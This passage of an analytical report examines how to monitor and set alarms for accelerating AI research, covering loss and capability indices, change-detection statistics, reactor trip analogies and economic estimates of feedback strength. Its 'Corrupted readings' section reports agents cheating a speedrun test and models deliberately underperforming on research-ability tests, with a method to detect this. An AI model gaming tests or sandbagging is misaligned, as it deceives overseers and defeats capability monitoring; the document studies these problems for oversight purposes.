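Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's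 version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, show the same pattern. Their losses are almost equal, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Patel (2026) argues more generally that two models with nearly identical losses may behave very differently on a given task. Kaplan also argues that developers could game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score. Kaplan would combine several measures, including an index of capability measured after all training.

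Pachocki had already conceded that the measure omits advances outside pretraining. Two other admitted weaknesses are problems of scale. Text is partly random, so loss can't fall below some minimum, but nobody knows what that minimum is. If it were 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37 percent of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.7, the same fall would have removed 71 percent. An alarm for accelerating progress could therefore go off under one assumption but not the other.

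Comparing models is also difficult, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well. Both have a total loss of 225, but the second model's average is 1.125. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could hide some of the progress in a period when the chart is nearly flat. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

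Perplexity might still be useful for watching one loop, in which AI speeds up progress in pretraining. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and these would show up directly in the loss. Loss already fell steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. A monitor would have to separate these causes before treating a faster fall as evidence of feedback. It would also need another measure for gains from reinforcement learning.

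### Corrupted readings

Even a good capability scale is misleading if the scores on it are wrong. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. Developers can also tune models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. It runs some evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, and it uses these results regardless of the outcome.

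A changing bias harms a feedback alarm more than a constant one does. If contamination always adds 5 points to an index, the index's yearly rise is still correct. If it adds 0, 1, 3 and then 6 points while true capability rises by 14 points a year, the measured gains are 15, 16 and 17, and progress seems to accelerate. Using new, secret questions for every reading would help. Agents can also cheat during a test. In METR's speedrun trial, some agents switched off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice.

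Unreleased models make the monitor's readings too low or too late. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. At its usual pace, the frontier gains about 5 points on Epoch's index in four months. A monitor that dated models by their release would show a lull and then a jump, even if progress had been smooth. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, so there was still a gap between internal and released models in November 2026.

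Inside access reduces the delay but doesn't make the readings easy to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A company could at least give a monitor the date each model finished training and first helped with research, along with a test result from that date.

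Finally, a model may secretly do worse than it can. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test of its research ability could hold back on it. Suppose a model could complete 50 percent of tasks of a certain length but completes only 40 percent. If success declined with task length as it did on OpenAI's own research tasks in October, the measured time horizon would be little more than half the true one.

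If a model treated a test of its research ability as safety work, a shortfall of this size could roughly halve its measured time horizon, assuming that success declines with task length as it did on OpenAI's own research tasks. OpenAI found essentially no such shortfall in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor comparing the two models could have recorded a slowdown while capability was still rising. OpenAI found the shortfall by giving the newer model equivalent tasks under two descriptions, and a monitor could make the same comparison at every reading.

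## Setting an alarm on noisy data in time to act

Even when a model performs at full ability on every test, its scores vary by chance, so an operator has to decide whether a high reading reflects a real change. An alarm that goes off easily will often be false. Stronger evidence requires more readings, and capability keeps growing while the operator collects them. A real change may also end before the evidence is strong enough, in which case the alarm never goes off.

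Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms more common. Jafari and colleagues propose rerunning their test of the growth exponent on a moving window of readings, and let the operator choose the significance level. At the usual 5 percent level, each test would have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the exponent were exactly 1, and twelve independent tests would have a 46 percent chance of at least one. The chance would be lower for their overlapping windows, but Jafari and colleagues don't calculate it. They leave sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the data, to future work.

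### Adding up small deviations

The standard sequential test is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that each reading adds the logarithm of a ratio to a running total. The ratio is how probable the reading would be after a change, divided by how probable it would be without one. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold.

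For readings that follow a bell curve, the calculation is simple. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. To detect a rise of one standard deviation quickly, the operator expresses each reading as y, its distance from 50 in standard deviations, and updates the total C:

new C = max(0, old C + y − 0.5)

The alarm threshold is 5. In the example, the true average rises to about 56.5 after the seventh reading.

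| Reading | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The highest value, 60.7, came before the change. It raised the total to 2.13, but the next two readings brought it back almost to zero. After the change, every reading added to the total, and the alarm went off at the fifth. An alarm that needed a single reading three standard deviations from normal would have missed the change.

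The next table gives the average number of readings before each kind of alarm goes off. The last column converts the CUSUM figures to time, assuming one reading a month.

| Rise in the average (standard deviations) | Single-reading alarm | CUSUM | CUSUM, monthly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 39 years |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10 months |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4 months |
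| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 11 weeks |

These alarms also watch for falls. An operator who cared only about rises would get half as many false alarms.

Xie and colleagues give a formula for the delay when false alarms are rare. For a rise of d standard deviations and an average of N readings between false alarms, it becomes

delay ≈ 2·ln N / d²

No other method can do substantially better under the same conditions. For a rise of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five readings to the delay, while halving the rise makes the delay four times as long. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also finds long delays for faint changes. The main obstacle is therefore a weak signal, and lowering the threshold does little to shorten the delay it causes.

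How long a detection delay lasts depends on how often the sensor takes readings. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, CUSUM took 60 readings to detect a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation. They point out that this is one second at 60 readings a second and two months at one a day. At one a month, it would be five years. A lower threshold would have shortened the delay, but it would have caused a false alarm long before the change.

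CUSUM also requires the operator to know the normal pace of progress. In AI, that pace has risen for years as companies bought more computing power. If an operator sets the normal pace half a standard deviation too low, ordinary progress triggers a false alarm about every three years (the second row of the table) instead of every 39.

### How many readings a growth exponent needs

The growth exponent p is harder to measure than the pace because it is the slope of a line through noisy speeds. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent readings, m, needed to detect an exponent of 1 + δ:

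m ≥ (z_{1−α} + z_{1−β})²·s² / (δ²·w²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of speed (strictly, only of its scatter around the fitted line), and w is the standard deviation of the logarithm of capability. The chance of a false alarm is α, and the chance of missing a real exponent of 1 + δ is β. The z terms are the corresponding distances from the center of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, which are 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 0.842 for β = 0.2.

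The standard error of the slope is s/(w√m). The alarm goes off if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above 1. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true exponent must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. Setting δ equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for m gives the formula.

Suppose the true exponent is 1.2, and s and w are both 0.3. These values are invented. Then

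m ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.3² / (0.2² × 0.3²) ≈ 155

At one reading a month, this takes 13 years. After two years, the monitor would detect an exponent of 1.2 only about a quarter of the time. An exponent of 1.1 would take four times as many readings to detect.

The 13 years assume that capability hardly changes. Under steady growth, a w of 0.3 means that capability rises 2.8-fold over the whole record, or about 8 percent a year. Faster growth spreads the readings out and makes the slope easier to measure. If the growth rate is g per year and readings are monthly, a record of T years has 12T readings and a w of gT/√12. The formula then becomes

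T³ ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)²·s² / (δ²·g²)

With the same s and δ, this gives:

| Doubling time of capability | Record needed | Growth over that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.9 years | 5-fold |
| 1 year | 3.1 years | 8-fold |
| 4 months | 18 months | 22-fold |

Faster growth makes the test reliable sooner, but capability rises more in the meantime. In the last row, capability grows 22-fold before an alarm can reliably detect the feedback.

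These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that monthly readings are independent. If a company produces a better model only every three months, testing it monthly gives four new readings a year, and collecting 155 would take 39 years. Testing more often doesn't solve the problem. Halving the interval halves each gain but leaves the index error unchanged. If that error causes most of the noise, s doubles and the formula requires four times as many readings.

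Errors in the capability readings also flatten the slope. If the logarithm of capability has a true spread of 0.3 and an error of 0.1, an exponent of 1.2 would look like 1.08. Jafari and colleagues suggest corrections, but these need either a second measurement with independent errors or a model of the errors.

### Why a growth alarm can work in a reactor

Nuclear reactors have automatic alarms for power that grows too fast. *Reactor Kinetics Summary*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, defines the reactor period as the time power takes to change by a factor of e, about 2.7. A period trip shuts down, or scrams, the reactor if the period becomes too short.

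The trip has time to work only because some neutrons are delayed, which also slowed the growth in Fermi's pile. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary* gives the average generation time as about 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. According to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, only 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed, but they raise the overall average to 0.08 seconds. At that average, power grows by about 1 percent a second if each generation is 0.1 percent larger than the last. With prompt neutrons alone, it would grow 400-fold in the 0.3 seconds that safety rods take to reach the core.

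An early-1960s memo from Atomics International, a reactor developer, describes a circuit that scrammed one of its reactors when the period fell below five seconds. To keep noise from triggering it, engineers slowed the electronics and added a delay of about half a second. At very low power, the full response, including the rods' fall, took 1.8 seconds. With a five-second period, power rises by 43 percent in that time. *The Log Count Rate Period Meter Used with Safety Circuits* analyses the same compromise, in which a filter reduces false scrams but delays the response to real emergencies.

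False scrams continued throughout the reactor's history despite these changes. Operators began to doubt their instruments, which the memo describes as a possible danger in itself. The remedy was to check other recorders, because a real power surge, unlike electrical noise in the period circuit, left spikes on several of them. An operator of an AI monitor could similarly compare a rise in the main index with results on secret tests or with the measured cost of a fixed research task.

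Reactors also do not depend on growth alarms alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a trip "anticipatory" if it stops a disturbance early but the plant's safety case does not rely on it. NRC's *Issue 90* counts five events with dangerously short periods in about 155 reactor-years at one type of plant. Older plants had no trip for the rate of power growth, and operators of that type of plant commonly disconnected the low-power trip after first loading the core. Other trips would still shut the reactor down at a fixed power level. NRC inspectors also found that operators often did little or no maintenance on anticipatory trips not mentioned in their licence conditions. A voluntary AI alarm could be neglected in the same way.

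*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) compares the slow parts of AI development to the neutrons that uranium releases late. Training runs take months, chip factories take three to four years, and human approvals add further delays. Pesce argues that institutions can govern AI only while they respond faster than it changes. He 
also argues that these delays are shrinking as companies develop systems that learn during deployment and face competitive pressure to skip approvals. The comparison is useful, but companies can change how they develop AI, while the share of neutrons that uranium releases late is fixed.

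A monitor based on the reproduction number R should distinguish fast feedback loops from slow ones. Suppose R is 1.1, with 0.8 coming from a six-month loop and 0.3 from a one-week loop. A lead then takes about 32 months to double. If all 1.1 came from the one-week loop, a lead would double in seven weeks. An alarm for the fast loops would have to go off well before their contribution to R reached 1, because above that level they could sustain growth on their own.

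### Explosive prices and slow recoveries

Economists have a test for explosive growth that does not require a physical model. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed it to detect bubbles in asset prices. For a price y, usually measured relative to dividends or another sign of underlying value, the basic equation is

y_t − y_{t−1} = a + b·y_{t−1} + noise

If b is zero, the next change does not depend on the price. If b is positive, a high price tends to rise further, and by more each time. The analyst fits the equation to many periods that end on the current date but start on different dates, and takes the strongest evidence that b is positive. To allow for the many start dates, the analyst uses simulated prices without bubbles to see how strong that evidence could look by chance.

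In monthly US stock data from 1871 to 2010, the test detected the run-ups to the 1929 and 1987 crashes and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. But the researchers already knew about these episodes and had more than a century of data. The test can also give false alarms when prices merely become more volatile, although later versions correct for this.

The equation would need changes before anyone used it on AI. Ordinary exponential growth gives a positive b, so a capability index that rose by the same percentage every month would set off the alarm. Applying the test to the logarithm of the index would fix this, because b would then be positive only if the percentage growth rate rose with capability. An analyst would also have to account for spending and computing power, as economists account for dividends.

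Ecologists look for the same slow recovery that sound technicians hear as ringing, and they call it critical slowing down. As a system nears instability, its fluctuations grow and each reading becomes more like the one before. In one experiment, researchers gradually added predatory bass to a Michigan lake dominated by smaller fish and left a neighbouring lake alone. The algae began to show these signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

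The same signs can appear when nothing is about to collapse. For example, slower swings in the weather also make successive readings more alike. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that could crash by chance but were not approaching a tipping point. Warning signs were common among those that did crash, so a researcher who studied only past collapses would overrate the method. Some sudden changes come without any slowing beforehand.

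AI development lacks the conditions that make these alarms usable. There has never been an intelligence explosion, so nobody can measure how often an alarm would miss one. Records of ordinary progress could help estimate the rate of false alarms. Reactor engineers know the equations of their system and can feed a test signal with a known period into the circuit. Their sensors respond in fractions of a second, while a capability index takes weeks or months to change by more than its error. Developers could test an AI monitor on simulated data, but the results would depend on the growth model they chose.

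### What slow recovery would look like in AI research

In Burtsev's model, critical slowing down means that one company's small lead over another fades more and more slowly as R approaches 1 from below. With v as the speed of progress, σ as frontier hardening and τ as the delay, the recovery time near R = 1 is approximately

(1/(vσ) + Rτ) / (1 − R)

The numerator is roughly the time one round of feedback takes. As R approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so the recovery time grows without limit. The table gives exact solutions for vσ = 2 per year and a delay of half a year. Recovery time here means how long a lead takes to shrink to 37 percent of its original size.

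| R | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 years |
| 0.8 | 4.6 years |
| 0.9 | 9.6 years |
| 0.95 | 19.6 years |

An operator could hardly detect this change. Ecologists often measure the correlation between each reading and the one before. With monthly readings, this correlation would be 0.982 at an R of 0.8 and 0.991 at 0.9. Even with five years of perfectly accurate readings, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.024, more than twice the difference between those values. Benchmark errors would make the change even harder to detect.

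Recovery is even slower in Burtsev's own scenarios. In the weakly supercritical one, R starts at 0.75 and vσ at about 0.08 per year, which gives a recovery time of about 50 years. R passes 1 in less than three years, so the loop would become unstable long before anyone could see how slowly it was recovering.

A company could create its own disturbance, for example by giving one research team a better tool, and then measure how long that team stayed ahead of a similar one. But if the lead lasted for years, new models and staff changes would obscure the result. Critical slowing down might be observable in a narrow loop where improvements run out within days or weeks, but it is not a practical warning for AI development as a whole.

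### Brakes that act on different parts of the loop

Jafari and colleagues propose that operators respond with power caps, limits on training jobs and data flow, changes to training settings, and evaluation gates, which hold back a model until it passes specified tests. They would sample power, temperature and data traffic at short, regular intervals. But the capability index depends on benchmarks, so a fast power controller could act on an old capability reading for months.

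These measures affect different quantities in Burtsev's model. The table starts with an R of 1.2, a vσ of 2 per year and a delay of half a year.

| Measure | Direct effect | R | Time for a lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2 | 3.7 years |
| A throttle that halves the pace | v is halved | 1.2 | 5.5 years |
| A six-month evaluation gate | τ rises from 0.5 to 1 year | 1.2 | 5.6 years |
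| Using a quarter less of AI's potential help | closure falls by a quarter | 0.9 | never, because the lead shrinks |

The throttle and the gate give people more time to act but leave the loop unstable, although in practice a throttle might also reduce R somewhat by lowering closure. Limiting how much AI contributes to research can stabilise the loop, but this is harder to enforce because inspectors would have to trace which ideas and programs came from AI rather than meter electricity.

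A fixed cap on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every four months, a cap that cuts a company's supply in half sets it back by only four months. The cap would have to fall to one eighth of its original level within a year to hold effective computing power constant.

A capability ceiling needs a rule that slows progress before the index gets there. Control engineers call such a rule a barrier condition. For a ceiling I_max, a simple version is

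dI/dt ≤ α(I_max − I)

Here α is a positive constant that the operator chooses, not the false-alarm rate. With a ceiling of 200 and an α of 0.5 per year, the index may rise by at most 50 points a year when it is at 100, 25 at 150, and 5 at 190.

To see why the rule works, let h be the remaining distance, I_max − I. The condition says that h can't shrink faster than αh, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The right side never reaches zero, so the index never reaches the ceiling. In the example, the index is at most 139 after one year and 192 after five. The proof assumes that the operator always knows the current index and can slow progress as much as needed. Jafari and colleagues do not show that their power caps and throttles could enforce such a condition on a real AI developer.

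### Growth before the brake takes effect

The barrier condition can fail if the operator reacts late. Someone has to check the alarm, agree on a response and carry it out, and capability continues to grow in the meantime. With a constant doubling time, it grows by a factor of

2^(reaction time / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months and the reaction takes six months, capability grows 2.8-fold (2^1.5) before the brake takes effect. To stay below a ceiling of 100, the operator would have to start braking when capability reaches 35.

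| Doubling time | Growth during a 1-month reaction | Growth during a 6-month reaction | Growth during a 12-month reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 months | 1.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 month | 2-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

Detection delay adds to the response time. If CUSUM takes ten months to detect a change and the response takes another six, capability that doubles every four months grows 16-fold in that time. Accelerating growth makes the overshoot larger. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, as in the forecast by Chan and colleagues, capability grows 3.1-fold during a six-month response, compared with 2.8-fold if the doubling time stays at four months.

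An AI developer whose capability doubles every four months would have to react within about two months to limit growth during the response to 43 percent, as in the Atomics International reactor. The developer would probably have to agree on the response in advance and automate its first steps. But automatic steps make false alarms more disruptive, so the developer is more likely to disable the alarm, as Bostrom feared.

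One solution is to use two thresholds. Suppose the operator takes monthly readings and watches only for rises, using the same CUSUM rule as before. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about every 10 years and detects a rise of one standard deviation in about six months. A threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 78 years but takes about ten months to detect the same rise. Crossing the lower threshold could trigger extra tests and a temporary limit on new training runs, and crossing the higher one could trigger a full pause. Preparations for a pause would then begin about four months earlier than with the higher threshold alone.

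After a pause, the operator can restart the CUSUM total at half the threshold instead of zero, so that the alarm sounds sooner if the correction did not work. In the version that watches for both rises and falls, this cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

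## Estimates of how strong the feedback is today

A feedback monitor needs estimates of the loop's gain and of frontier hardening. Economists have estimated the ratio between them from the history of software, mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. Most of their central estimates are somewhat above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but they apply to a scenario in which AI does all the research. Most calculations for the loop in 2026, which still includes people, fall below the threshold.

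### The research production function

The estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured as the efficiency of AI software. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 1, doubling A leaves the speed of progress unchanged, so the percentage growth rate halves.

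With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls as A rises. AI can change this, because a company with more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, as Ord explains, L can be replaced by C·A, where C is the available computing power:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, growth accelerates if the exponent is above 1, which requires λ/β to be above 1. In Burtsev's terms, λ is the gain and β the hardening, so λ/β is the reproduction number R. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because A determines how many AI researchers a company can run, not how intelligent they are.

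Analysts can estimate λ/β without knowing either exponent. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If this rate stays constant while the number of researchers grows steadily, the added labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty. With g_A and g_L as the growth rates of technology and labour, this means λ·g_L = β·g_A, or

λ/β = g_A/g_L

If the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and the efficiency of their software doubles every 9, the ratio is 12/9, or 1.33.

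### Returns to research in past software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared methods for estimating such equations in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and got a ratio of 0.83 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden looked at computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for vision and language models. The figures below come from Tadepalli's comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

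These ratios all assume that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, the exponent becomes 1 + θλ − β, where θ is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent. Acceleration then requires θ times λ/β to be above 1. The last column gives the θ at which this product equals 1.

| Estimate | Field | λ/β | Range | θ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
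| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | above 1, so impossible |
| Eth and Davidson | several | – | 1–4 | 0.25–1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

The conclusion depends heavily on the field chosen. Li and colleagues based their 74 percent chance of acceleration on a range identical to Ho and Whitfill's for computer vision. The same calculation gives about 97 percent for language models, if the range for language models is also a 90 percent range, and 13 percent for chess. Language models are the most relevant field, but their record is short, and developers have published little about the computing power they used since 2024.

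The estimates are less independent than their number suggests. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The method also assumes that AI systems doing research would face the same λ and β as the people whose work produced the data.

### The loop with people still in it

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the present loop, in which AI does only part of the work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in software multiplies three quantities, and the product must be above 1:

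- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency comes from the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, which corresponds to a value of 6.5.
- The response of research to capability is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

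For the product of the three quantities to reach 1, the unknown response must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. The estimate of this response comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product 0.56.

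Both inputs to this result are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold for all stages of development. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
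|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Eight of the nine results are below 1. The exception combines the fastest published rate of algorithmic progress with staff productivity reports that are probably inflated. Research also needs computing power, so the effect on total research effort should be smaller than the effect on staff productivity.

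But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent response would be about 17 percent per point, above the threshold. Surveys taken only at the beginning and end of the period can't rule this out.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response from spending. Older studies imply that one more index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the response equals this figure times inference's share of research spending. If that share is 10 percent, the response is 1.5 to 3 percent per point, far below 15. If it is 50 percent, the response is 7.5 to 15 percent, and the upper end almost reaches the threshold.

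No company has published the share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate even half a year old could be badly out of date. Faster growth in research effort also lowers the estimated return to research unless efficiency grows faster too. Two of the paper's coauthors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

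### Naam's factor of 5 to 10

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If Naam's estimate is right, AI raised research productivity only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, which is close to the lower end of METR's survey. If productivity had risen fourfold, the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

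If inference makes up 10 percent of research spending, the spending method gives almost exactly Naam's range of 5 to 10 times. But that factor would then shrink as companies spent more on AI research labour. If inference made up 50 percent, the loop would need to be only one to two times stronger. A shortfall of 5 to 10 times in 2026 therefore doesn't imply that the threshold is many years away.

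Naam's evidence is that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. Of the OpenAI research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models completed only 86 percent without help. In July, the models could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability, while an extrapolation from benchmarks implied tasks of about four hours. A chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

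This is good evidence that AI can't yet run the whole process, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, which depends on how much more research a company gets from a better model. If staff needed to correct the model half as often, research could speed up considerably even if there were still no fully autonomous projects.

Naam also expects a runaway only if developers find accelerating returns, which he thinks would take a major conceptual breakthrough. In Jones's equation, however, growth can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided that AI labour grows fast enough to compensate. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes research about 30 percent less productive per unit of effort, but the extra AI labour raises effective effort by about 50 percent. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on the sizes of the two effects, and he says that better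 data could change it. The blog's author remained agnostic when introducing the essay because the argument rests on many assumptions.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable units. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the leading researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models. His model instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

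Progress eventually stalls if AI only becomes more efficient or only learns to do more tasks. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold under Tadepalli's main assumptions, because people still have to do the other half. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two ratios to be above 1.

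The efficiency ratio divides the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research labour. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency. The most direct one uses the falling price of answering a fixed set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The combined estimate is that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

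To estimate the capability ratio, Tadepalli works out how quickly the work that only people can do is shrinking. He takes METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. Long tasks are rare enough in METR's set that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, he gets a ratio of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

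Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of the combinations. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency ratio was not above 1. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are weak and the model omits the computing power that experiments need.

The capability ratio may also depend on how reliable the agents need to be. Tadepalli assumes that the required success rate doesn't matter, because METR found the same doubling time at 50 and 80 percent reliability. On OpenAI's research tasks, however, the rough estimate of the 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. Using that growth rate in Tadepalli's formula lowers the ratio from 3.45 to about 0.6. Capability could therefore be the limiting factor if research needs reliable agents.

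### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. At an elasticity of zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and any extra labour is useless. Above 1, labour replaces experiments well enough that adding more of it can raise research output without limit.

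The table shows research output when labour grows and computing power for experiments stays the same. It assumes that both inputs are equally important at the start, when output is 1.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which covers almost the whole table. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

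Leaving out experiments can also make past returns to research look too high. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while staff doubles and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. If an analyst counts only staff, λ/β is 1.6, which implies an acceleration. If staff and experiments each contribute half of research effort, the ratio falls to 1.16. AI labour could then replace only the contribution of staff, so θ is 0.5 and the strength of the loop is 0.58, which implies a slowdown.

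Training compute could also limit the feedback, because algorithmic progress has so far helped large training runs most. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. If their computing power stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs.

### Limits to parallel work

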